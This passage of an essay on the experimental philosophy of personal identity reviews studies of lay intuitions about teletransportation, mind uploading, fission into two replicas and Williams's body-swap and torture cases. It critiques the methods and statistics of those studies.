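Weaver and Turri noted that people who have watched Star Trek may have learned to play along with teletransporters, whatever they would otherwise believe. They therefore tested a different procedure. Doctors copy all of Derek's memories and traits into both halves of his brain, then move one half into a healthy body grown from his stem cells and keep the other half in a tank as a backup. When the patient woke and hugged Derek's wife, 74 per cent of 50 participants said that Derek had hugged her. This shows that many people will accept that someone survives in a new body even when the procedure is not one they know from Star Trek. It does not show how Star Trek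 affected answers about the teletransporter, because the transplant patient keeps half of his living brain, while the teletransported man keeps none of his. Weaver and Turri did not ask participants what they watched.

Differences between the participants are a less likely cause. Both teams used Mechanical Turk, and the average ages were 32 and 36. De Freitas and Rips later tested a version of Derek's story with two replicas, and most of their participants also accepted the replicas as Derek, which is some evidence that the story matters more than the sample. However, participants could choose only one replica, the other, both, or not sure, so nobody could answer that Derek was dead.

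The difference in timing could justify different answers. In the laboratory, the copy exists while the original is alive, so there are two bodies, and killing one of them looks like killing a person. Derek and the figure on Venus never exist at the same time. Someone who thinks a replica continues the traveller only if there is no better candidate could accept Derek's survival and deny their own survival in the laboratory without contradiction. They might say the copy was already somebody else before the scientists killed the original. Animalists would not accept this, since the traveller's body is gone in both stories.

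Alternatively, many people may feel pulled both ways, and the details of a story may tip them. Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that people usually disagree about long-debated philosophical cases mainly because each person has intuitions on both sides, and only partly because different people have different intuitions. He grants that the evidence is indirect and inconclusive. He and Ivar Hannikainen later asked participants how conflicted they felt about fifteen thought experiments and tracked their mouse movements as they answered. According to their summary on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, people were more likely to feel drawn to an answer they had rejected if many other people chose it. If this holds for the teletransporter, neither 86 per cent nor 24 per cent measures a settled lay opinion. It would also explain why a few sentences about waking up in the copy's body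 had such a large effect.

### What lay people think about uploading

Research on lay attitudes to uploading a mind into a computer is easier to find, but most of it measures whether people approve of uploading. Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, came closest to asking whether the person survives. They built a website that tells the stories of two uploaded characters through clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*, and 128 participants spent an average of 71 minutes on it. Uploading destroys the brain in these stories, as the teletransporter does.

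Thirty-eight per cent said they would upload if their body was dying, and many others were unsure. Only 28 per cent would accept existing as a copy, while most wanted to remain an original. Most were noticeably concerned that the upload would not truly be them. When they chose a description of the new existence, a minority called it a direct continuation of their previous self, and the most popular answer was a new chapter in their life. Thornton and colleagues think this fits the theory that the original and the copy are both "you" at the moment of copying. But people also talk about a new chapter when they retire or move abroad, so the answer does not show that they had thought about identity. The study had no control group, and Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that the clips may have influenced the answers.

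Thornton and colleagues asked these participants to rank thirteen benefits of uploading. "Being there for loved ones after death" came first with 165 points, compared with 98 for increased happiness. That reason to upload does not depend on surviving, because the upload might comfort the family even if it is a different person.

A more basic doubt is whether the copy would have any experiences. Knobe discusses a study by Justin Sytsma and Melissa Snater, who asked people to imagine that scientists scan their body and brain and build an exact android duplicate, with a computer simulation in place of a brain. Participants rated how far they agreed that the android would feel pain when injured. Many strongly agreed, and many others strongly disagreed. Lay answers about uploading, like philosophers', may therefore reflect doubts about computer minds, so they are a poor substitute for answers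 about teletransportation.

Religious belief may matter too. In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, a survey of 1,007 people, those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered were the least likely to approve of uploading morally. They might expect uploading to kill them because the soul would not follow the data into the computer, but they might equally think that it works and that people have no right to use it. Their disapproval is consistent with either view. Thornton and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Michael Laakasuo's research group, in which people who knew and liked science fiction were much more likely to approve. This makes Weaver and Turri's worry about Star Trek more plausible, though people can like a technology without believing they would survive it.

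Recent studies have not closed this gap. *Emerging Media Use and Acceptance of Digital Immortality* (2025) measured how far young, well-educated Chinese adults accept technologies for transferring consciousness, using a scale adapted from general research on technology acceptance. The researchers warn that the scale may miss ethical and existential concerns. They also collected written reactions to scenarios but coded them only as positive or negative, so the results don't show the participants' reasoning.

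*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies and brains for future revival, and who have thought about survival more than most. One respondent wrote that "Identity is as identity does." On this view, a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would remain enthusiastic, while an emulation of a doubter would be distressed to learn what had happened. If so, uploaded people's testimony would mostly reflect their earlier beliefs, and the first successful uploads would probably all be enthusiasts.

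### Would people use a teleporter?

Opinion polls have not addressed survival either. Pew Research Center (2014) asked Americans, in an open-ended question, which futuristic invention they would most like to own. Three per cent named a teleporter, compared with 9 per cent each for time travel and for better health or cures for disease. Smith (2014) explains in *From teleportation to robot servants* that the survey was about which changes people expected in the next half-century and whether they would welcome them.

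We can infer little from the three per cent figure about how many people would step into the machine, since each person could name only one invention. In the same survey, Pew asked people whether they would use some other technologies, and 48 per cent said that they would ride in a driverless car and 26 per cent that they would get a brain implant to improve their memory or mental capacity. It did not ask whether they would use a teleporter. The answers would have been hard to interpret anyway, because most people probably picture the television version, in which the passenger obviously arrives.

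Willingness to travel also depends on the alternative. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent sure that the traveller survives. She would be reckless to use the machine for a weekend on Venus, because she would be taking what she believes is a one-in-five chance of death to avoid a spaceship journey. If a disease were going to kill her within a week and the machine could build her replica without it, the same belief would give her an excellent reason to use the machine. A survey that asked only whether she would use it would count her as a sceptic in the first case and a believer in the second.

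Thornton and colleagues asked about the second kind of case, in which the body is dying anyway. Fewer than four in ten said yes, although even a small chance of surviving would seem better than none. The rest did not necessarily expect to die in the procedure. Some rejected any extension of life on religious grounds, and others thought that death gives life its value. Many participants feared mental abuse, the loss of meaning, or hackers. Such fears are strongest for people who believe that the upload would really be them, since nobody needs to dread what happens to a stranger in quite the same way.

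## What do people say when there are two of the same person?

The arguments from the New Scanner and from the replicas on Mars and Io both rely on the rule that a person can be in only one place at a time. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm saw "no possibility whatever" that someone could turn out to be both of two later people. Parfit used the rule as a premise when he reasoned that after fission he "cannot be one and the same person as the two resulting people" (quoted in *Replication Ethics*, 2017). Weaver and Turri wanted to know whether ordinary people accept the rule.

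They had noticed that Parfit himself once hesitated. In 1971 he imagined sitting a maths exam with time to try only one of two ways to solve the last problem. He imagined that he could disconnect the halves of his brain, work on both methods at once, and then reunite his mind to write down the answer. Parfit thought it natural to say that both streams of thought were his, because the mind soon reunited and there was only one body. But two bodies could live at opposite ends of the earth, and he thought it would then be "intolerable" to deny that they were different people.

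### Derek on two planets

In the Double condition of Weaver and Turri's first experiment, 50 people read a version of Derek's story in which he asks to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars. The machine sends his information to both planets. A figure steps out in each apartment at the same instant, while the house on Earth is empty. Each woman hugs the figure in front of her and says she is happy to see him.

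Seventy per cent said that Derek hugged his wife and Derek hugged his mother. The true figure is plausibly between about 56 and 81 per cent, so even at the low end, a majority would give an answer that breaks the one-place rule.

Participants were less sure where Derek was. When they had to tick every place he was at the end of the story, 56 per cent ticked both Venus and Mars, so at least seven of the 35 people who said he was hugging both women did not put him on both planets. They then rated the statement that both women were hugging Derek, "the same person who was just on Earth", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Seventy per cent agreed to some extent, but the average was 4.08, where 4 means "somewhat agree".

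Weaver and Turri ran five more experiments, most of them to rule out a reason for discounting this result. The table gives the answers for the stories with two travellers.

| What the story involved | People | Derek did both things | Derek was in both places | Agreed that it was the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Teletransporter, wife and mother | 50 | 70% | 56% | 70% |
| 2. Half of Derek's brain in each of two new bodies | 51 | 73% | 51% | 69% |
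| 3. Fetching clothes or infants, with no greetings | 101 | 78% | 81% | Not asked |
| 4. A stay of a second, an hour or a week | 154 | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| 5. Different changes in weight | 100 | 77% | 88% | 78% |
| 6. Short story with exact times | 48 | 70% | 79% | 88% |

The brain transplant was meant to answer the worry about Star Trek and to reach readers who might judge differently if the procedure cut into the body. In the third experiment nobody greets Derek, because readers might have deferred to his wife and mother or simply wanted them to have him back. In one version he has left a shirt on Venus and trousers on Mars, and in the other an infant daughter and an infant son. The answers to the two versions did not differ significantly. In the fourth experiment, it did not matter whether the men rested for a second or a week before collecting the clothes. In the fifth, it did not matter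 whether both gained five pounds or one gained five while the other lost five.

From the third experiment on, however, the two travellers step back into their machines, and an instant later a single man appears on Earth with the shirt in one hand and the trousers in the other. If one traveller has gained five pounds and the other has lost five, the man on Earth weighs what Derek weighed at the start. This is close to the maths exam, where the mind reunites and Parfit agreed that there was one person throughout. The ending also makes some of the answers hard to interpret. The man on Earth has both garments, whoever he is, so a reader has little reason to say that Derek fetched one and a stranger fetched the other.

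Only the first two experiments leave two men in existence, which is the case that troubled Parfit. Only about half of the participants there placed Derek in both places, and in the transplant story the average rating for "the same person" (3.82) was not reliably above the midpoint of the scale. The wording of the question may explain part of the difference from the later experiments, where participants had to answer yes or no for each planet. A list of boxes is easier to leave incomplete. The later question also covered any point in the story, not just the end.

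The last experiment rules out confusion as the main explanation. In its short story, Derek leaves at 2:00, a man steps out on each planet at 2:01, and one man is back on Earth at 2:02. Eighty-eight per cent of readers agreed that the same person had retrieved the shirt and the trousers, compared with 8 per cent when a maid fetched the trousers.

Weaver and Turri admit there must be a limit somewhere. They did not ask whether one person could be in a hundred places, or in two places for decades. They also did not ask about replicas who develop different memories and beliefs, as one would expect of two people living at opposite ends of the earth.

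### Animals, icebergs and a hamster

Psychologists had already found similar answers about things other than people. Weaver and Turri describe a 2006 study in which Rips, Blok and Newman asked adults to imagine an animal in a "duplicating device" that made two duplicates and then destroyed the original's matter. This is essentially double teletransportation, and many participants judged that both duplicates were the original. In 2011 Rips told people about an iceberg that breaks in two, with one part to the east and the other to the west. Between 32 and 54 per cent, depending on the experiment, said that both were the original iceberg. He checked how they understood "both" and found that they meant both at the same time. More people gave this answer when he emphasised that each iceberg might be entitled to be the original in its own right, and fewer when he emphasised the formal properties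 of identity.

One explanation is that people track a thing through time by its causal history, the chain of events connecting the earlier thing to the later one. *Beliefs in afterlife as a by-product of persistence judgments* (2006) applies this account to cups and cars as well as spirits. The two icebergs share the same history up to the break, which gives no reason to prefer either.

In *Folk Teleology and Split Entity Identity* (2025), Zeng and Rips asked 58 students about objects such as Gollywag, a tube its owner uses for pole jumping. One morning he finds two shorter tubes near where it was, and only one of them works for pole jumping. The students were told that the question was about identity, not resemblance, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely each tube was to be Gollywag. They gave higher ratings to pieces that kept the original's function, but few thought a piece without that function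 was very unlikely to be the original.

These ratings are ambiguous. A student who thinks each tube has a fair claim to be Gollywag might mark 3 and 3, and so might a student who thinks only one tube is Gollywag but cannot tell which. The same uncertainty could explain some of the "both" answers about Derek, because Weaver and Turri did not offer "not sure" as an option. It cannot explain most of them, because 62 per cent still chose "both" when De Freitas and Rips retold the story with that option.

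In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012) showed children aged five and six a duplication instead of describing one. In an article for HuffPost, Hood describes the machine as two metal boxes with dials, lights and switches. An experimenter put a toy in one box and closed the door. After a few seconds, the other box buzzed and turned out to contain an identical toy. The children concluded by themselves that the machine had copied it.

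Then the children met a live hamster. The experimenter told each child that it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken back tooth. To give it some memories, the experimenter whispered the child's name into its ear, showed it a picture the child had drawn, and had the child tickle it. The machine then seemed to copy the hamster, but the second hamster was really its sibling. The experimenter asked the child whether each hamster had the marble, the heart and the tooth, and whether it remembered the name, the picture and the tickling.

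A third of the children said the copying had failed and the second hamster had none of these properties. The rest were much more likely to think the machine had copied the physical properties than the memories. According to Scientific American, about half doubted that the hamsters shared memories, and about 70 per cent did when the first hamster was named Dax. The children thought events recorded by a digital camera were more likely to carry over than a hamster's memories, so they did not have the same doubt about machines in general.

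Weaver and Turri list this study among findings similar to their own, but Hood and colleagues asked what the second hamster was like, not whether it was the first hamster, which was still in its own box. The study is more relevant to the assumption that the teletransporter's replica has all of the traveller's memories. A philosopher can stipulate this, but a reader with these children's doubts will not imagine such a replica, and may think that the traveller has died for that reason alone. Adults may have fewer of these doubts than six-year-olds.

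### What happens when one candidate is better

De Freitas and Rips do not believe that people who answer "both" really think of one person as two. Suppose an academic looks at a photograph of an eight-year-old and decides that the child grew up to be both him and an entertainer sitting in the same room. By transitivity, he would have to be the entertainer. If he really believed this, they argue, he would think the entertainer had a right to his belongings and his lovers, and nobody lives as if that were true.

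On their account, the mind keeps a single representation for each individual, and later candidates compete for it. They take the idea of competition from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person continues as whichever later person is the closest continuer, provided that person is close enough. They therefore expect people to pick one candidate whenever there is a reason to prefer it.

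Their own laboratory story fits this well, since 87 per cent of participants identified with the original alone when the scientists left it alive. It is also a better test of Parfit's New Scanner than Derek's story, because in Derek's story nobody is left on Earth. When the original survives, most people side with Parfit, although the labels "the original you" and "the copy" must have made that answer easier to give.

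In the third experiment, 176 participants first read the version with a killing and the full description of waking up as the copy. On the next page, the scientists revive the original with electrical stimulation, so that both are alive. If candidates compete, people who had identified with the copy should return to the original. The share who chose the copy alone did fall, from 32 to 16 per cent.

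The percentages in De Freitas and Rips correspond to 56 people who first chose the copy. After the revival, 19 still chose the copy, 13 switched to the original, 23 switched to "both" and one switched to "neither". The theory predicts the switch to the original, but the largest group switched to "both", which the theory is supposed to rule out. De Freitas and Rips acknowledge that this pattern fits an intransitive concept of identity, but reply that such a concept cannot explain the 13 who switched to the original. That is fair, but their evidence then shows that people differ, not that most people follow one rule.

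### Who may get into bed with Derek's wife?

De Freitas and Rips next studied fission, where neither replica has a better claim to be the original person. People might answer "both" because the two replicas are so alike, without thinking about what that answer implies. To test this, they told 269 people that Derek's machine had sent him to a friend's house and a relative's house at once. One group answered the question "who is Derek". The other read that both figures return to Derek's house that evening, where his wife is getting ready for bed, and had to say who could get into bed with her.

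Sixty-two per cent of the first group said that both men were Derek, and 57 per cent of the second said that both could get into bed with his wife. De Freitas and Rips report that this decrease is significant (p = 0.03) and take it as a sign that the answer "both" does not reflect a deep commitment.

The evidence for a decrease is weak. The groups had 138 and 131 people, so the five-point difference has a margin of error of about twelve points and could easily be due to chance. The significant result comes from a multinomial regression, a statistical model that compares "both" with one other answer rather than with all the other answers together.

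Even if the difference is real, it is small. The question about the bed was a hard test, since people who think that both men are Derek might still hesitate to send two men to one woman's bed, yet 57 per cent were willing to. People seem to accept the practical consequences in other cases too. When participants in a study by Woike and colleagues imagined splitting in two, most divided a sum of money evenly between the copies. These results do not seem to show that people give up the answer "both" when they understand what it means.

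### Imagining two viewpoints

The last experiment was about imagination. This time each participant was the traveller, arriving at two houses at once. About half of the 208 participants rated their agreement with "I exist at both houses at the same time" from 0 to 100. Before giving the same rating, the others had to imagine experiencing both houses at once, write down what they saw, heard and smelled, and choose the picture that best matched what they had managed to imagine.

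| What participants managed to imagine | Share | Average agreement with "I exist at both houses" |
|---|---|---|
| Being two consciousnesses at the same time | 26.2% | 71 |
| One consciousness watching both scenes side by side, like a split screen | 30.1% | 80 |
| One consciousness switching back and forth | 24.3% | 82 |
| One consciousness seeing the two scenes superimposed | 19.4% | 82 |

Almost three quarters imagined a single consciousness, yet average agreement was high in every row. De Freitas and Rips conclude that people endorse "both" but cannot mentally represent it. They compare this to four-dimensional space, which people can accept but cannot visualise.

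The comparison supports the other side at least as much. A mathematician who cannot picture four-dimensional space still has a concept of it, and her inability does not show that the concept is really three-dimensional. Believing something about a case is different from being able to picture it, and the one-place rule was supposed to describe what we believe.

It is also unclear what would count as successfully imagining being in both houses. If the traveller were in both, one replica would see the friend's kitchen and the other would see the relative's, but neither would see both. The natural way to imagine this from the inside is to picture one house and then the other. De Freitas and Rips count switching back and forth as evidence for a transitive concept, but someone who firmly believed that she would be in both places might well choose it.

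They also suggest that many people took "both" to mean identifying with one replica and then the other. That is possible, but the statement participants rated included the words "at the same time", and Rips's own iceberg experiments had given evidence against a similar misreading.

### One person in two places, or two people?

Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate the one-place rule from transitivity. People who answer "both" think that Derek before the trip is the man on Venus and also the man on Mars, so by transitivity those two are the same man. They contradict themselves if they also say that the two are different men. If they say instead that one man is in two places, they break the one-place rule but not transitivity.

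Weaver and Turri tested the one-place rule, and most of their participants answered consistently. In the fourth experiment, 82 per cent agreed that the same person had retrieved the shirt and the trousers, which implies that B is C. De Freitas and Rips call "both" an intransitive answer because they assume that B and C are two people, as the academic and the entertainer plainly are. They did not ask their participants whether the two replicas were the same person, so they cannot tell which "both" answers were intransitive.

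Lewis's view is another consistent reading. On this view, two people shared Derek's body all along, so one of them hugged his wife, the other hugged his mother, and both could correctly be called Derek. But anyone who held this view would have to deny that the same person fetched the shirt and the trousers, and few participants denied that.

So the ordinary concept of identity may be transitive and still allow a person to be in two places. The best evidence that it doesn't allow this is that 87 per cent identified only with the living original, but in that case only one candidate had the old body. Where the candidates are equal, "both" was the most common answer in every experiment that offered it, including those of De Freitas and Rips, who acknowledge this. They suggest that participants might see that each replica would be the traveller if the other did not exist, and choose "both" because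 they have no reason to prefer one. This is a reasonable guess, and close to what Rips found when he emphasised entitlement in the iceberg story. It is less plausible for the participants who went on to agree that the two replicas were the same person.

### Why "both" matters for survival

People who answer "both" think a replica can be the traveller even when there is another. They therefore reject the first premise of the argument Parfit adapted from Williams, that the replicas on Mars and Io cannot both be the traveller. On their view, defenders of the psychological view also do not need to avoid the contradiction by adding the condition that nobody else has an equal claim. Most of Weaver and Turri's participants did not apply that condition. Adding a second replica lowered the share who accepted every replica as Derek only from 86 to 70 per cent.

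People who answer "both" also have less reason to follow Parfit in separating identity from what matters, because someone who thinks he would be both people who result from fission can still believe that identity is what matters.

The answers to the different stories, taken together, suggest a common view that the traveller survives as the replica unless they are still there in the old body. The New Scanner argument is directed at this view. But no group of participants judged all of these stories, so we don't know how many people hold both parts of this view.

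Neither team also asked participants who answered "both" whether Derek would have died if the man on Venus were killed in an accident and the man on Mars were unharmed. If both men are Derek, he is dead on Venus and alive on Mars. Participants who followed the one-place rule would not have this problem.

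## Do people think a person goes with the memories or with the body?

In the stories about Derek, every replica has both his memories and a body just like his, so the answers can't show whether people think a person goes with the memories or with the body. Most experiments that separate memories from body go back to two stories by Bernard Williams, whose argument about rival claimants Parfit adapted to the teletransporter.

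### Williams's two stories

Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, imagines a machine that swaps the information in the brains of two men, A and B. Afterward, the man with A's body has B's memories and character, and the man with B's body has A's. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the resulting men $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on selfish grounds, which man should get the money and which the torture.

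Suppose A wants the money to go to the man with B's body. If the experimenter does as A wishes, the man with B's body remembers making that choice and congratulates himself. If the experimenter does the opposite, the man with B's body complains that he made his choice to prevent this. Williams tries other combinations of choices, and each time the man with A's memories reacts as though A's choice had been his own. Similarly, if B enters the machine hoping to lose some dreadful memories, the man with A's body is disappointed to find that he still has them. It seems natural to say that A and B have exchanged bodies, and that each would be wise to identify with his memories.

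Williams then imagines being held captive by a man who says he will torture him tomorrow, and he is frightened. The captor adds that Williams will have forgotten the warning by then, but this is no comfort, since forgetting a threat does not stop anyone from carrying it out. Williams will also have lost all his other memories, but an accident victim can wake up in great pain without knowing who he is. Williams will have impressions of a past he never lived, as a madman might. Finally, these impressions will match the life of another living man, because the captor will copy them from that man's brain. Williams thinks he should be afraid at every stage, because no state of mind short of unconsciousness or something like it prevents pain, and beliefs about the past do not make torture hurt less.

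This case is A's half of the body swap, told from A's point of view. In the swap, A's choice to have the man with his old body tortured seemed wise, but here he dreads the torture.

### Six steps from one story to the other

The torturer doesn't mention the man who will end up with Williams's memories, and someone might object that this man is the one Williams should worry about. To test the objection, Williams describes six operations on A. A knows in advance that the experimenter will torture the man with A's body after each operation.

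1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories, and his character changes.
3. A's character changes, and he acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
4. The new character and memories fit a real person, B.
5. They come from B's brain, and B stays as he was.
6. They come from B's brain, and B receives A's character and memories in return.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in case 1, and it is hard to find a later case in which he should stop fearing it. It can hardly matter to A whether his false memories happen to match somebody's life, or whether they came from that person's brain. Cases 5 and 6 differ only in what happens to B. But case 6 is the body swap, where A's old body seemed to belong to B.

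One reply is that the change is gradual and some cases are borderline. Williams thinks this might satisfy an observer but doesn't help A. If five people know that one of them will be hurt, each can be partly afraid, because he will either be the one hurt or not. But if there is no answer to whether A will be the one in pain, A doesn't know what to expect, and he can't anticipate a pain that is only half his.

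Another reply is that the man with A's body is A in case 5, where nobody has a better claim, but not in case 6, where the man with A's memories has a better claim. Williams thinks this would suit lawyers who have to award property to somebody, but he doesn't see how it could calm a man who was afraid of being hurt. He ends by saying he is "not in the least clear" which option it would be wise to choose, although he leans toward the body.

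Williams also noticed that people favoured the mind in the body swap, which he told in the third person, and the body in the torture story, which he told in the first. This is odd because one might expect people to favour the mind when they think about a case from the inside, and the body when they think about somebody else.

Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the self and the future*, argues that the first-person view does not favour the body either. In his version, the torturer promises to leave the victim's mind intact but says the victim will wake up and suffer in a strange body with a strange brain. That is just as easy to imagine and just as frightening. From the inside, it seems, a person can expect pain after losing his memories or his body. Ninan concludes that these judgements support the simple view (also called the further-fact view), but he doesn't claim that it is true.

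### Brain transplants with and without the memories

Williams relied on his own reactions, but in 2005 the psychologists Blok, Newman and Rips asked other people. In their story, a man called Jim has his brain moved into a robot body. The brain keeps Jim's memories in one version and loses them in the other. Participants rated how far they agreed that the result was "still Jim", and they tended to agree when the memories remained and disagree when they didn't. Both versions put the same brain in the same robot, so participants must have been responding to the loss of the memories.

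Nichols and Bruno (2010), in *Intuitions about personal identity*, repeated the experiment with a scale from 0 to 9. The average answer was 5.95 when the memories survived and 4.09 when they did not, a statistically significant difference. The second average shows only slight disagreement, since the midpoint of the scale is 4.5. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* points out that most people could have agreed that the person survived even with such an average. For example, if six people in ten answered 6 and the other four answered 1, the average would be 4.0.

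Nichols and Bruno then tested a milder version of the torture story. To deal with an infection, doctors will permanently eliminate a patient's thoughts, memories and personality traits, and then give the patient a series of painful injections. Participants imagined being the patient and overwhelmingly agreed with the statement "you will feel the pain", as Williams would have predicted.

Nichols and Bruno found the same pattern of answers whether they told the stories in the first or the third person, so Williams's switch from "he" to "I" does not explain why people answer the two stories differently. In the third-person version of the pain story, Nichols and Bruno asked whether a man called Jerry would feel the injections.

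Nichols and Bruno also suggested that mentioning pain may lead readers to assume that some stream of consciousness continues through the operation, even if no memory does. Some participants justified their answers by saying that experience, or a "sense of feeling", would continue. Nichols and Bruno's other suggestion was that readers may imagine the pain, ask whose it is, and name the patient because they have no ready way to think of a new person starting to exist in an old body.

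### What people say survival requires

Another experiment by Nichols and Bruno used no story. They asked participants what would be required for a future person to be the same person as them. According to *How Many of Us are There?* by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, over 70 per cent mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality. Over 80 per cent then disagreed with the statement that a future person would not need any of the participants' own memories to be them.

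This is hard to reconcile with the pain story. If a future person needs some of my memories to be me, then after the doctors have erased them all, the patient who feels the injections is not me. Nichols and Bruno took the answers to the general question as some support for the psychological view. They also found that most people still stressed psychological characteristics just after reading a story that favored the bodily view. But when they asked participants directly whether psychological or bodily continuity was more important for survival, the majority for psychological continuity was too small to rule out an even split.

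People may also have taken "the same person as you" in the general question to mean qualitative similarity rather than staying alive, and so listed what makes them the individuals they are.

Tierney, Nichols and colleagues think people have at least two ideas of what a person is, one as a collection of psychological traits and another as something closer to a living organism. They support this with two experiments in which some participants first read that a person's core traits change a lot in early adulthood, while others read that the traits stay stable.

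In the first experiment, 182 people imagined having just been caught cheating in an exam they took a week or a year earlier. Reading that traits change led people to think they deserved less punishment if they had cheated a year earlier, but not if they had cheated a week earlier. In the second experiment, 132 people rated how anxious they would feel about a root canal a week or a year ahead. They were more anxious about the nearer one, but what they had read about traits made no difference. Tierney and colleagues conclude that people think of themselves as a set of traits when they consider punishment but not when they anticipate pain.

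They suggest that memory works in a similar way. People with severe amnesia may remember no events from their lives but still know what their personality is like. Someone who remembers a childhood experience from the inside doesn't check whether the child had the same character they have now. Imagining the future seems to use some of the same mental processes, so people can easily imagine feeling pain without thinking about their traits.

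The root canal experiment is weak evidence about survival, however. It split 132 participants into four groups, so it could have missed a small effect. More importantly, nobody who reads that students change after graduation concludes that the student will die. The experiment found that an ordinary change of character doesn't reduce anxiety about pain, but Williams asked about losing the whole mind.

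### Is "still Jim" the same as "the same person"?

Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016), in *Folk concepts of person and identity*, reply to Nichols and Bruno that people probably do not apply a single concept of personal identity to all these stories. They may have one idea of what it takes to be a person and another of what it takes to be the same individual. Someone could then say that a man in a permanent vegetative state is still Jim but no longer a person. They would answer "Is it still Jim?" and "Is it the same person?" differently, although a philosopher might expect the same answer to both.

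Their own experiments included a case of this sort, in which a car accident leaves someone in a vegetative state. They report that participants did not treat psychological continuity as necessary, either for being a person or for being the same individual. This contradicts what Nichols and Bruno inferred from the transplant story, and it is evidence against the view that ordinary people agree with Locke about personal identity.

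Like Nichols and Bruno, Berniūnas and Dranseika relied on the assumption that participants who keep using someone's name think the same individual is still there. Dranseika, Dagys and Berniūnas later questioned this assumption in *Proper names, rigidity, and empirical studies on judgments of identity across transformations* (2020), because people also say that Vegas is no longer Vegas without thinking that one city has replaced another. A participant who denies that the robot is still Jim may mean only that it has lost everything Jim's friends valued in him.

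### A larger retest

Williams's puzzle depends on people giving two incompatible answers. They must say that losing one's memories in a transplant is fatal, but also that a patient whose mind has been erased is still there to feel the injections. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments*, a 2024 paper by the philosophers Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller, Caroline West and Wen Yu, tested whether people give both answers.

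Their first experiment used eight stories that varied in three ways. The patient had either a brain transplant into a new body, while the doctors destroyed the old one, or an operation that erased the mind to prevent an infection. The procedure either succeeded or failed, and the doctors either gave painful injections afterwards or did not. Each participant read one story, written in the second person, and answered yes or no.

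In the failed transplant, the doctors scanned the brain in its new body and found none of the patient's memories, beliefs or values. In the failed erasing operation, the doctors still wiped the patient's mind, but bodily continuity was also lost. Williams's puzzle predicts that most people will say they survive each procedure when it succeeds but not when it fails.

In all eight conditions, a significant majority of the 733 participants answered yes. Most thought they survived a transplant that preserved none of their mind, and most thought they survived when both mind and body lost continuity. Losing continuity reduced the number who said yes, but only in some of the stories.

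| Story | Question | Effect of failure on the share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant, no injections | "Do you survive the procedure?" | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Transplant, then injections | Will you feel the pain? | No detectable change (p = 0.23) |
| Mind erased, no injections | "Do you survive the procedure?" | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Mind erased, then injections | Will you feel the pain? | No detectable change (p = 0.89) |

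The two significant drops were similar in size. If the groups were about equally large, the test statistics and the clear majority who still said yes imply that failure lowered the share saying yes by very roughly 20 to 30 percentage points. So a sizable minority think that losing their mind would be the end of them.

Latham and colleagues tried to find out why most people said yes in a second set of experiments with 1,109 participants. People may have assumed that a stream of consciousness continued through the operation even after the memories had gone, so the researchers told some participants that no such stream connected the mental states before the procedure to those after it. Most still said that they survived, and their answers did not differ significantly from those in the first experiment. Participants may also have trusted the doctors, who presumably would not offer an operation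 that killed the patient. Replacing the doctors with scientists who had no interest in whether the patient survived made no significant difference either.

The remaining idea was that people find it hard to think of a new person coming into existence. To test this, the researchers gave the patient who wakes up a name of their own and asked whether that person woke or felt the pain. They also asked participants if they themselves were that person. Of 392 participants, 62.5 per cent said yes. The other 37.5 per cent said no, though in some of the stories the patient had kept all of the participant's memories.

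This last figure is perhaps the most informative, because it comes from the only question in these experiments that was directly about identity. Asking whether the named person wakes up does not settle who that person is, because someone who thinks the original person died in the operation and a stranger woke up can still answer yes.

### Half the participants were left out

The first experiment lost 52 per cent of its participants, mostly because they failed a check on whether they had understood the story, and the second lost the same share (1,202 of 2,311). Latham and colleagues reply that many of Nichols and Bruno's philosophy students had also misunderstood the pain story (33 per cent in one version and 44 per cent in another), and that the students who understood it gave the same pattern of answers as the whole class.

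Excluding many participants doesn't necessarily distort the result, since careless answers tend to hide a majority rather than create one. But it can bias the result if the people excluded for misunderstanding tend to favor a particular answer.

The check in the first experiment may have raised the share of people who said they survived a failed transplant, by failing some participants who understood the story and passing some who didn't. It asked what the procedure "is expected to" do to the patient's memories and personality. In a failed transplant, the memories are expected to remain but actually disappear. A participant who was struck by the loss and answered "eliminate all" would have failed the check despite understanding what happened. A participant who skipped the second half of the story and never learned of the failure could have passed.

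In the version with scientists, however, the check was about what the procedure had actually done. A clear majority still said they survived the failed transplant, and their share was not significantly different from that in the original story. The wording of the check therefore probably does not explain the majority, though it may have affected its size.

### Does "will you feel the pain?" measure survival?

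A bigger problem is that the researchers asked people who read about injections whether they would feel the pain, and asked everyone else whether they survived. Latham and colleagues conclude that mentioning pain seems to cancel the effect of failure, though they are unsure why. But asking the two groups different questions could have produced the whole difference between them.

The question about pain may be a poor test, because the word "you" in it already refers to the patient who wakes up. A reader who accepts the wording has accepted that the patient is her, just as Williams follows every step of the torturer's predictions because the torturer keeps saying "you". Omoge (2023), in *Imagination, Thought Experiments, and Personal Identity*, reports that Nichols now thinks only thought experiments that avoid "I" can teach us about the self, if any can, because imagination responds to that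 word in a peculiar way. The story about Jerry avoids the pronoun, and people answered in the same way, so the pronoun cannot be the whole explanation. Still, "Jerry will feel the pain" also uses the patient's old name for the man who wakes up, and on an ordinary reading the sentence is true if the body known as Jerry's is in pain.

The question "Do you survive the procedure?" has a different weakness, which is that "survive" can mean just being alive when an operation ends. A family would say that their father had survived brain surgery even if he recognised nobody afterwards. Participants who said yes after a failed transplant may have meant only that the patient was still alive. That would explain why most participants said yes in every condition and why the researchers' changes made so little difference.

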